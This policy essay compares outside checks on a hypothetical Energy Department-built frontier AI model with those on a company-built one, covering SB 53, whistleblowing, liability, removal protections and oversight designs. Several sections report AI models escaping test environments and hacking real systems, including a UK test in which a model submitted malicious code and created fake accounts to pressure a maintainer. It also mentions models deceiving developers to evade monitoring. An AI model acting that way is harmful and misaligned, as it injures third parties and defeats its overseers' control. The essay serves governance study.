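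Livermore's model would go through tests designed by DOE's own Genesis Mission team. DOE could also ask CAISI for a second opinion, but CAISI relies on other agencies for much of its expertise. It chairs the TRAINS taskforce, whose founding members included DOE and ten of its laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Some of the best-qualified testers would therefore be colleagues of the people who built the model. Livermore's managers could not punish a CAISI analyst who objected, but CAISI is under the Commerce Secretary, who would answer to the president who had promised the model.

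### Reporting the break-in

SB 53 might not require the company to report the break-in at all. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- a breach of the model's weights that causes death or injury
- actual harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

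A break-in that hurts nobody and does limited damage does not fall into the first three categories. It would fall into the fourth only if the model had deceived the company and the test had not been designed to provoke such deception.

This gap mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law, SB 53, did not apply. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

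Other companies made similar disclosures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), Meta was the third major developer to disclose a break-in, and Google later confirmed one too.

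Disclosure led to investigations. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exclusion covers this kind of testing.

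Being honest could therefore hurt the company in the example. Staying silent would also be risky, because the firm it had hacked could find out, go to the press and sue.

Livermore would report the break-in to DOE. Federal agencies must tell Congress about a major security incident within seven days, but Congress wrote that rule mainly for attacks on the agencies' own systems. The FTC cannot use its consumer protection powers against another federal department. The hacked firm could call the FBI, but DOE could classify the details. If a congressional committee learned what had happened, it could hold hearings and cut the project's budget, which would hurt far more than a fine under SB 53.

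California's reporting system is also fairly closed. Incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and from January 2027 the state only has to send its legislature an anonymised summary each year. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

### Internal use

The laboratory and the company might both start using the model before releasing it. The company could have it write code and help train its successor. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state can't order the company to stop using the model, though the attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own published plan.

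Voluntary access can give outsiders a better view. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, see internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR could criticise the company publicly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers to speed up.

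Livermore might use its model to design materials or weapons. It would not have to send a risk assessment of that work to any outside body, apart from whatever SB 53 still required of the contractor. The DNFSB could ask questions if the model affected safety in Livermore's plutonium building, but it could not ask about hacking. A manager at the laboratory or the company who turned the model off would slow down colleagues who depended on it, and would have to justify the delay to superiors who wanted the project finished.

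### Release

The company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released the model. It could also give the government early access under the voluntary framework in the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

In practice, the government has restricted releases anyway. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a wider launch in July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes these events and argues that companies can no longer safely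 refuse to take part. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the arrangement a form of involuntary licensing.

This is the strongest check on the company in the example. A Commerce official worried about the break-in could block the release without losing any revenue. But the check is unreliable because nobody outside the process knows the rules. The White House showed the finished framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear. The Defense Department was also in a legal fight with Anthropic at the time of the export controls, so an outsider can't easily tell a safety decision from a political one.

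DOE would decide whether to release Livermore's model. The Commerce Department could object, but the dispute would be settled by the president, who would already have promised the model by a certain date. DOE also prefers open weights, which it could not recall once people had downloaded them. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has invited outside groups to help develop evaluations for its open models, so independent scientists might notice a problem before release, but they would have no power to delay it.

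### Whistleblowing

Suppose an engineer wants to report that managers are ignoring the break-in. At the company, SB 53 bars retaliation for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on their response to each report. If a dismissed engineer shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

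These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer who ran the hacking test would probably qualify, but one who worked on the training software might not, and would then have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report lawbreaking.

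Livermore's staff are in some ways better protected. A 2013 federal law covers any employee of a federal contractor who reports a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain others. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would help the engineer here, who has seen a worrying sign but can't prove a specific danger.

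A Livermore engineer who told a journalist about a classified model could go to prison, while the company's engineer would more likely face a lawsuit. The government can also withdraw the Livermore engineer's security clearance, which would end their career in classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, so an engineer who lost one in retaliation would find the decision hard to challenge.

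### Liability

The hacked firm could sue the company for negligence. The company would have to hand over internal records, and a jury could award damages. If the company had broken its own safety plan by carrying on after the break-in, the attorney general could also seek a fine.

Suing over Livermore's model would be harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not for policy judgements, such as a decision to accept some risk to finish sooner. It also doesn't cover the negligence of contractors, who employ most of Livermore's staff. The firm could sue the contractor, which could argue that it had followed DOE's instructions. Even if the firm won, DOE would normally reimburse the contractor with taxpayers' money unless senior managers had acted in bad faith. The managers who ignored the problem might lose only part of their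 fee.

### A company on the department's machines

In a third version, the company trains the model on El Capitan under a DOE contract, much as private reactor builders now work under DOE's authority. The table lists who outside the project could stop or punish it in each case.

| Step | Company alone | DOE laboratory | Company on DOE's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | Nobody, apart from investors | Congress, by refusing money | DOE, by refusing machine time |
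| Security | California, if the company breaks its own plan | Nobody outside DOE, short of the president or Congress | DOE, which controls the site |
| Testing | Nobody can stop the run, though CAISI can warn | Nobody can stop the run, though CAISI can warn | DOE, if the contract lets it halt the run |
| Break-in | FTC, possibly the EU, rarely California | Congress can investigate and cut funds | FTC and possibly the EU |
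| Internal use | California, if the company breaks its own plan | Congress, if it learns about the work | California, unless the contract conflicts with SB 53 |
| Release | Commerce Department, through export controls | The president | Commerce Department, and DOE under the contract |
| Whistleblowing | Courts, mainly for safety staff | Inspector general and courts | Both sets of protections |
| Liability | Courts | Courts, with wide immunity | Courts, but the company can say it followed DOE's instructions |

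The third version has the most formal checks. DOE could cut off access to the machine without cancelling a project of its own, and the company would still be subject to the FTC. A DOE official who stopped the run would disappoint a partner but would not have to admit that DOE had built something unsafe.

DOE could write contract terms that overrode parts of SB 53, and the company could use those terms as a defence in court. If DOE had publicly promised that the partnership would succeed, DOE officials would have nearly as much reason to continue the training run as at Livermore. The company could then operate with the secrecy of a weapons laboratory while keeping the profits.

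### The Energy Department as promoter and tester

DOE has a good claim to test AI models. Few people outside its laboratories can legally judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, because the relevant facts are classified. CAISI needs DOE's experts for that work, whoever built the model.

But DOE also promotes AI. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) promises breakthroughs in "energy dominance, discovery science, and national security". Energy Secretary Chris Wright wants companies to be "free to move fast" and to form partnerships with the laboratories, according to GovCIO's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. CAISI, with help from other agencies, tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three companies have contributed to the Genesis Mission. A DOE tester might be lenient towards a partner, or harsh towards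 a competitor if DOE built its own frontier model. There is no public evidence that either has happened.

A Senate bill would give DOE a much larger role. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a DOE evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Developers that refused could not release their models and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

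The bill bans release only if a developer does not take part. A company could cooperate fully, receive a report that its model was very dangerous, and release the model anyway. DOE would use the results to recommend permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licensing.

Livermore's model shows the problem with choosing DOE as the regulator. The bill applies to a "person" developing a model for use in commerce, which probably doesn't include the department itself. A model for internal government use might not be covered even if a contractor trained it. If the bill did apply, DOE would evaluate its own model and decide whether its own contractor owed a fine. The bill would also require DOE to propose options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", although DOE might be the department that took over the companies' work.

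AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 as not enacted when its staff collected a copy in February 2026. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 if this Congress doesn't pass it.

### The UK institute's investigation of itself

A state body can cause an accident even if it only tests models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

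The institute then investigated its own incident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The institute published these findings within about three months, so other testers can learn from them.

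However, the institute had less reason to criticise its own staff for giving the model internet access than to be frank about another organisation's model. Anthropic, which had different interests, also published an assessment of the event, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If Livermore had both built and tested the model, DOE could have been the only organisation with the evidence.

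### The case that state training would be safer

A public laboratory doesn't need its model to make money. After the break-in, Livermore could pause for six months without losing customers, whereas the company might lose its lead and its next round of investment. This is an advantage, but Livermore would face political pressure from the president's deadline, and its contractor would also worry about its fee.

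Better security is a stronger argument for government ownership. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. In the example, a classified network would have protected the weights and probably prevented the break-in. A company could get some of this protection through government help or a site like Livermore, so the risk of theft is a reason for government involvement but not necessarily ownership.

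Belfield argues that a joint project between companies, the United States and its allies could be safer, more secure and less prone to misuse, and proposes it as an alternative to both corporate and purely national projects. Allies would have their own reasons to object to a dangerous run. If Livermore ran a purely national project, its managers and NNSA would not have to hear those objections.

Supporters of state training can also point to inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments. DOE's inspector general could demand Livermore's records and tell Congress about the break-in, while no equivalent official has a standing right to inspect the company. But an inspector general can't halt a training run and can be fired. Trump fired DOE's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later found that he had broken the law by firing eight of the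 others but did not reinstate them.

Congress can stop the project by cutting its funding, which makes it the most powerful outside check on Livermore. But it usually sets budgets once a year, and the whole training run would take about four months. The government has faster internal channels. In its first year, the CRITIC system for urgent intelligence warnings cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified report that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. An AI project could copy this system so that the president would hear about the break-in quickly, but that would do little good if the president were determined to meet the deadline.

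### The case that it would be less safe

Critics of state training worry about secrecy. Companies also keep secrets, as Anthropic's redactions show, but theirs can come out more easily. A court can order a company to produce a server log, and the company can't classify the log to prevent that. If a firm sued over a hack by a classified DOE model, DOE could invoke the state secrets privilege, and the firm might never be able to prove who had attacked it.

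Rivalry also affects both projects. The company fears losing customers to a competitor, while Livermore's sponsors would fear falling behind China. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research* (2025) compared the scale of the Genesis Mission to that of the Manhattan Project. Officials who saw their project that way might see a pause after the break-in as a threat to national security, and few would want to be blamed for giving a foreign rival the lead.

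The most serious objection to training the model at a national laboratory is the lack of an outside enforcer, though the example shows that the company has few enforcers too. The company could still face the FTC, a lawsuit from its victim and, most importantly, a government willing to block the release. Those checks are incomplete and sometimes political, and they depend on the government having no stake in finishing the model. A government that trains the model itself can better protect it against theft but has much less reason to block its release.

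## Ways to make an overseer of the state independent

Before an outside body could check a government AI project, Congress would have to decide whether the body could stop the work, what its staff could see, who could fire its members, who would pay for it and what the public would learn. DOE's nuclear sites have suffered from poor decisions on nearly all of these points. Better options exist, but they take more time, require more money or reduce secrecy.

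### The power to stop work

The DNFSB could only advise, so NNSA could exempt its own underground laboratory in Nevada from fire protection rules. If an AI overseer had real power, the project might need its approval before each major step, as a reactor builder needs a licence from the NRC, or might be free to proceed until the overseer ordered it to stop.

Requiring the overseer's approval to proceed is much stronger than letting it order a halt, because a delay in the review also delays the project. If the overseer has to order a halt, the project's managers gain by answering questions slowly. A training run on a machine like El Capitan might take four months, and it could easily be over before the overseer had enough evidence to act.

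An overseer that can refuse permission will sometimes refuse wrongly, and it may become too cautious, as critics say the NRC has. A president who believed China was close behind would demand a way around a refusal. Congress could let the president override a refusal in writing, but require an explanation to Congress within a few days. A president who overrode every refusal would turn the overseer back into an adviser, but could not later claim that nobody had warned of the danger.

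### Access and staff

In 2026 DOE officials withheld information from the DNFSB. To avoid the same problem, a law could let the overseer of a government AI project decide for itself what information it needs, and give its staff their own accounts on the project's systems so they can read training logs and test results without asking. The project's managers could not then cut off information as easily as NNSA stopped its regular reports from Nevada.

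Wider access gives spies more people to target. The overseer's staff could read most records without being able to copy the model's weights, which would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Engineers may also write less frankly if they know an inspector will see their drafts. In 2019 Congress dealt with a similar worry by giving the DNFSB access to DOE's internal deliberations and barring it from publishing them.

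An overseer with access also needs the expertise to interpret what it sees. The AEC's regulators depended on the agency's reactor-building side for evidence about emergency cooling, and CAISI now depends on DOE's laboratories for much of its expertise on weapons. An AI overseer would need its own engineers and enough computing power to run its own tests. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much.

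The engineers would also need security clearances. If DOE granted them, it could remove an awkward inspector by withdrawing their clearance, and the Supreme Court's 1988 ruling on clearances would make that decision hard to challenge. Another agency could grant the clearances instead, but this would duplicate some checks and probably slow the start.

### Money

In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission moved money from safety research on existing reactors to its fast breeder programme, over its own regulators' objections. An overseer therefore needs a budget that the project's managers can't cut or redirect.

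The NRC gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates. Fees work less well inside government, where they only move public money between departments and the project's managers could dispute every bill. Congress could instead reserve a fixed share of the project's funding and computing time for the overseer. Two percent of a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is enough for extensive testing and a little more than the estimated compute for training Genesis-Science-1.

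An overseer funded by a fixed share, though, would get more money whenever the project grew, so its managers would have some reason to want a bigger project. A fixed sum for several years would avoid that, but could leave the overseer short of money if the project expanded quickly.

### Publication and exemptions

DOE gave its rewritten reactor orders to ten companies months before it showed them to the public, and neighbours of the Fernald plant learned about contaminated wells three years after DOE did. An AI overseer could have the authority to publish its rules and findings without asking the department that runs the project.

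Some findings would be dangerous to publish. A detailed report on how a model broke out of a test environment could help others repeat it, and a list of a model's abilities would show foreign governments how far the project had got. Members of Congress with access to classified material could receive the full report while the public got a shorter one. An official outside the project would have to settle disputes about what to black out, because the department could otherwise use classification to hide its mistakes.

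Exemptions from oversight also need limits. The Atomic Energy Act's exclusion for DOE contractors has no end date, and NNSA recently approved permanent exemptions from safety basis requirements at its Pantex warhead plant. Congress could make every exemption for an AI project expire after a year and require the president to report and justify each one. Reporting and renewal would take officials' time, and an exemption might lapse in the middle of legitimate work. Presidents can also renew exemptions almost automatically, as they did for the Air Force site at Groom Lake. Requiring Congress to vote to extend any exemption past its second year would make automatic renewal harder.

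### Who can fire the overseers

A president who can dismiss an overseer's members can weaken all its other powers. Until 2026 Congress usually prevented this, as it did at the NRC, by giving members fixed terms and allowing the president to dismiss them only for good cause, such as neglect of duty.

The Constitution sets out how the president appoints senior officials but mostly leaves out how they can be removed. In 1926, in a case about an Oregon postmaster, the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss executive officials without the Senate's consent. In 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, it made an exception for the Federal Trade Commission, reasoning that Congress could protect the commissioners from dismissal because their work resembled that of a legislature or a court. Congress relied on that exception for decades, including when it created the NRC.

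President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He did not accuse them of misconduct, but told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

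Chief Justice John Roberts treated the FTC's work as executive because the agency writes rules that bind private parties, decides cases against them in its own proceedings, and sues them in federal court on the government's behalf. He held that the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises executive power.

The NRC writes binding rules, grants and refuses licences, and penalises companies that break its rules, so its commissioners' protection from dismissal probably has no legal force now. The majority did not rule on the NRC, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent listed it among the commissions likely to come under presidential control (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). The legal scholars interviewed for that article disagreed about how much the ruling settled. Joel Eisen of the University of Richmond said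 that no legal doctrine now stopped a president from firing any member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, whose members have similar protection. Ari Peskoe of Harvard said that the ruling did not explicitly end that protection, and that a dismissed commissioner could still go to court. A dismissed NRC commissioner could also sue, but would probably lose.

Roberts argued that the old arrangement made it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible. If the president controls the officials who carry out the law, voters know whom to blame when those officials do it badly. This argument is serious when the president regulates private companies. It is weaker when the president also runs the project being regulated, and weaker still if the project is secret, because voters can't hold the president responsible for decisions they don't know about.

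### What Congress can still protect

The ruling leaves room for bodies that exercise "no part of the executive power". Roberts mentioned powers to investigate and inform, which can count as helping Congress rather than carrying out the law. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history, which an AI regulator could not plausibly be said to have. The justices left open whether Congress can protect the judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court.

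Congress therefore faces a trade-off between an AI overseer's power and its independence, one that did not exist when it created the NRC. An overseer that could forbid a training run would almost certainly be exercising executive power, so the president could fire its members at will. If it only inspected the project and reported to Congress, its members might stay protected from being fired, but it could not stop any of the work.

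An overseer's head can be protected from dismissal. The Comptroller General, who leads Congress's auditor, GAO, serves a single 15-year term, and the president alone can't dismiss them. But an overseer with this protection can still struggle to get information. GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of his energy task force, and a court dismissed the case in 2002.

Fixed terms, Senate confirmation and limits on how many members can come from one party would remain as safeguards after the ruling. The Court noted that it usually removes only the invalid clause on dismissals and leaves the rest of a law in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that Congress could also require a quorum, or more than a simple majority, before an agency acts. It warns that an agency with such rules might act slowly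 or not at all.

Whether those rules would restrain a president depends on whether the agency must vote to approve a training run or to halt one. Suppose an AI commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to approve a run. If the president fires the two members from the opposing party, the remaining three can't approve anything, and the project has to wait until the Senate confirms a replacement. But if the commission needs four votes to halt a run, the same firings leave it unable to do so.

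DOE can keep working while the DNFSB lacks a quorum. If DOE had needed the board's approval, the empty seats would have stopped the work, and the White House would have had a strong reason to fill them. Congress could reinforce an approval rule by barring the department from spending money on any run the commission had not approved.

The drawback is that a few senators could halt an urgent project by refusing to confirm any members. A president could also nominate a loyal independent to satisfy the limit on members from one party. Letting members stay after their terms until a successor arrives would reduce vacancies, though Congress largely ended that practice at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

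### Britain's licensing of its warhead factories

Britain has put nuclear weapons work under a civilian regulator, an arrangement that DOE's defenders said would be impractical in the United States. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains the warheads for Britain's Trident missiles at Aldermaston and Burghfield. For decades the sites were exempt from licensing because they belonged to the Crown. The government handed their management to a private contractor in 1993 and ended the exemption in 1997. Since then, AWE has needed the same kind of licence as a nuclear power station.

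The licence has 36 standard conditions, which cover matters such as safety cases (documented arguments that an activity is safe), staff training, changes to buildings, and emergency plans. AWE must review its safety cases periodically, and one condition requires it to shut down any operation if the regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), directs it to. ONR can also prosecute and serve formal notices requiring improvements. Its security-cleared inspectors visit the sites, and it regularly reports on the sites to a committee of local representatives.

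ONR has used these powers. In 2012 AWE found corroded steelwork in a building where it handled enriched uranium and stopped work there, and ONR served a formal notice over the structure. In 2018 a court fined AWE £1 million after an electrical flash nearly injured a worker. AWE's Aldermaston site spent much of the 2010s on ONR's list of sites that needed extra attention.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is independent partly because of its place in government. It answers to the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no reactors or warheads. It charges the sites it regulates for most of its costs. Ministers appoint its board but generally can't direct its decisions on particular sites. Parliament was free to design the regulator this way because Britain has no equivalent of the rule in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

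Some of the work stays outside ONR's control. A separate regulator inside the Ministry of Defence oversees warhead designs, and the ministry also regulates security at AWE. The old exemption still covers sites the ministry runs itself, such as the submarine base at Faslane in Scotland. A similar law for AI would cover a contractor's laboratory but not a model trained by a department's own staff.

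Licensing has not prevented delay or overspending. The National Audit Office reported in 2020 that a new warhead assembly building at Burghfield was about six years late and that its cost had risen from £734 million to about £1.8 billion. But the office put much of the blame on the ministry, which had started building before the design was ready and had not worked closely enough with the regulators at the start. AWE continued to supply warheads throughout.

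British licensing avoids the trial-like public hearings that the DNFSB feared opponents would use to block weapons work. But the public also loses a chance to question the evidence, which makes the regulator's honesty more important. Since the Ministry of Defence took full ownership of AWE in 2021, a fine mainly moves money from one part of government to another, so the power to shut down a process matters more than the power to fine.

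### Two departments that inspect each other

A 2002 American law requires laboratories to register before they handle certain germs and toxins, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. Its regulations explicitly cover federal, state and local government agencies, as well as companies and universities. New York and Illinois, by contrast, limited their AI laws to "nongovernmental" developers.

Two agencies run the pathogen programme together. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of the health department, covers germs that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service covers those that threaten livestock and crops. Both departments also work with the germs themselves, so since 2012 the agriculture inspectors have led inspections of the CDC's laboratories, and the CDC's inspectors have led those of the Agriculture Department's laboratories.

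Inspectors check a laboratory's security, equipment, records and training before it registers and at intervals afterwards, and they can arrive without warning. The FBI vets everyone who will have access to the germs. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the programme can suspend its registration, which makes further work with them illegal. In a public health emergency, the health secretary can exempt a laboratory for 30 days and extend the exemption once.

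The CDC has used its suspension power against the military. In July 2019 it halted work with these germs at the Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, over problems that included how the laboratory decontaminated waste water. It let the Army resume some of the work that November.

An accident at the CDC tested cross-inspection in June 2014. One of the agency's Atlanta laboratories may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax that they thought was dead, though nobody fell ill. Agriculture Department inspectors investigated and found further failures, including anthrax kept in unlocked refrigerators. They had good reason to be thorough, because the CDC had also accidentally sent one of their department's laboratories a flu sample contaminated with a deadly strain of bird flu.

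In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had spent about a decade sending out live anthrax labelled as dead. Inspectors had visited Dugway many times without preventing this. They could check locks and records more easily than they could tell whether the Army's method of killing the spores worked. AI inspectors could miss problems in the same way if they checked a developer's paperwork but didn't run their own tests.

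GAO concluded in 2017 that the programme was still not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw. Two agencies that inspect each other also have a reason to be lenient, since either may respond to a harsh report with one of its own. The public would find such leniency hard to detect, because the law keeps much of the information about individual laboratories confidential.

The Commerce Department's CAISI could inspect DOE's AI models. This would be cheap and quick to arrange, but, as in the Livermore example, both departments would answer to the same president. The Fort Detrick suspension worked in part because no president had a stake in keeping that laboratory open.

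### The Pentagon's test office

Before 1983 the American armed services largely judged their own new weapons. Congress then created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an official inside the Pentagon who has no part in buying weapons. The director approves the plans for testing major weapons under realistic conditions, with ordinary troops operating them, and reports the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

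The Pentagon can't move a major weapon beyond low-rate production until its director of operational test and evaluation has reported on whether the tests were adequate and the weapon worked. In 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, after it did badly in tests that the director's new office oversaw.

But the director can't forbid production, and "low-rate" production can be large. The F-35 fighter did not get approval for full-rate production until March 2024, mainly because a simulator needed for its final tests was years late. By then the manufacturer had delivered more than 990 aircraft. An AI project with a similar rule could use a model widely in-house while officially still testing it.

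The president can fire the director at any time but has to explain the dismissal to Congress. This gives the director little protection, but it would probably survive *Trump v. Slaughter* and at least makes a dismissal visible.

The office's size had no such protection. On 28 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader) and to end its contractor support. He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. CNN reported that the order came soon after the office had decided to oversee tests of Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. The timing doesn't prove that this decision led to the cuts, but if it did, nobody outside the Pentagon could have stopped them in time.

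The Pentagon had published a manual on testing AI-enabled systems only about five months earlier, in December 2024, so the office had new and difficult work to do when it lost half its staff. Hegseth could not abolish the office, because Congress had created it by law, but he could halve it without Congress's consent. A law creating an AI overseer could set a minimum number of technical staff. A minimum would make it harder to cut waste, and a hostile secretary could still fill the posts with unqualified people.

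### A safety board for a government AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the 2025 proposal by Hastings-Woodhouse, is unusual because it is designed for the government's own project. It assumes that the United States has brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at any mental task, under direct federal control. It recommends seven features:

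- **Information escalation:** Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training compute grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability.
- **Pause protocols:** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run for a short time, and longer pauses need increasingly senior approval.
- **Board oversight:** A board of civilian experts votes on whether the project may take its riskiest steps.
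- **Audit and risk monitoring:** One team checks whether the project follows its safety rules, and another estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
- **A geopolitics division:** Specialists follow rival countries' progress and plan for crises, such as the theft of the model.
- **A verification project:** A national laboratory develops ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement to limit AI.
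- **An automated research plan:** The board sets limits on how far AI systems may speed up AI research.

Under the pause protocol, an engineer who saw a dangerous sign would call a duty officer, the only other person needed to stop the run. The officer would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the engineer would have to justify the pause in writing. If nobody could settle the matter sooner, the board would decide. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power, and suggests that staff could instead request a pause if the project thought sabotage was the greater danger.

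Staff with less urgent concerns could use a process modelled on the NRC's, in which a three-person panel from outside the employee's chain of command reviews a technical disagreement. A representative could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. The project's managers would have to resolve the dispute, not just record it.

The board would have much more power than the DNFSB. An act of Congress would authorize it to permit or forbid a training run at a new level of compute, and its members would have the same access as on-site contractors. The technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe at four points: before training, after initial training, before internal use, and before giving a model access to more systems. The board would need a supermajority to let the project continue, so vacancies would hold up the project, unlike vacancies at the DNFSB.

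The proposal predates *Trump v. Slaughter*, which badly weakens it. A board that can forbid a training run exercises executive power, so a president could fire members who voted no. Under the voting rule, though, the project could not continue until the board had new members. The proposal also counts the board as part of the project's leadership, which gives its members a stake in the project's success. The auditors, too, would be inside the project, although Hastings-Woodhouse suggests making them a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

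Finding the members would be difficult too. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk. According to the proposal, the project may also be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can prove it safe, so pauses are likely. A president who had started the project to beat China might therefore refuse to create such a board. The features would bind only the government project, because the proposal assumes that the state has already centralised private companies' work.

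### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would provide most of the new body's money, and independent technical experts would sit on its board.

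At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The body would decide which models counted as frontier by their benchmark scores rather than their training compute. This would cover dangerous models trained with little compute, but developers would not know for certain whether the rules applied to a model until they had finished training it.

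*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, recounts that Hassabis published the idea on 14 July 2026 and that Bloomberg reported three days later on a similar plan under review at the White House. According to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that plan, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. The report left open how the regulator would be funded and what tests it would run.

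Thomas, who had proposed a similar body in April, argues that it has become more attractive since *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president would control any federal agency that supervised it, but could not fire the board of a private non-profit. Thomas would give independent members two or three more seats than industry, and terms of over four years. Only the board could remove its members. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, including salaries high enough to attract good engineers.

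This is a clever answer to the removal problem, but it works best for private companies. American courts don't let a private organisation make binding rules alone, so the supervising agency would have to approve the body's rules. The courts would be even less likely to let a private organisation give orders to a federal department. If DOE refused to submit a model, the supervising agency would have to take the matter up with another part of the executive branch, and the president would settle it.

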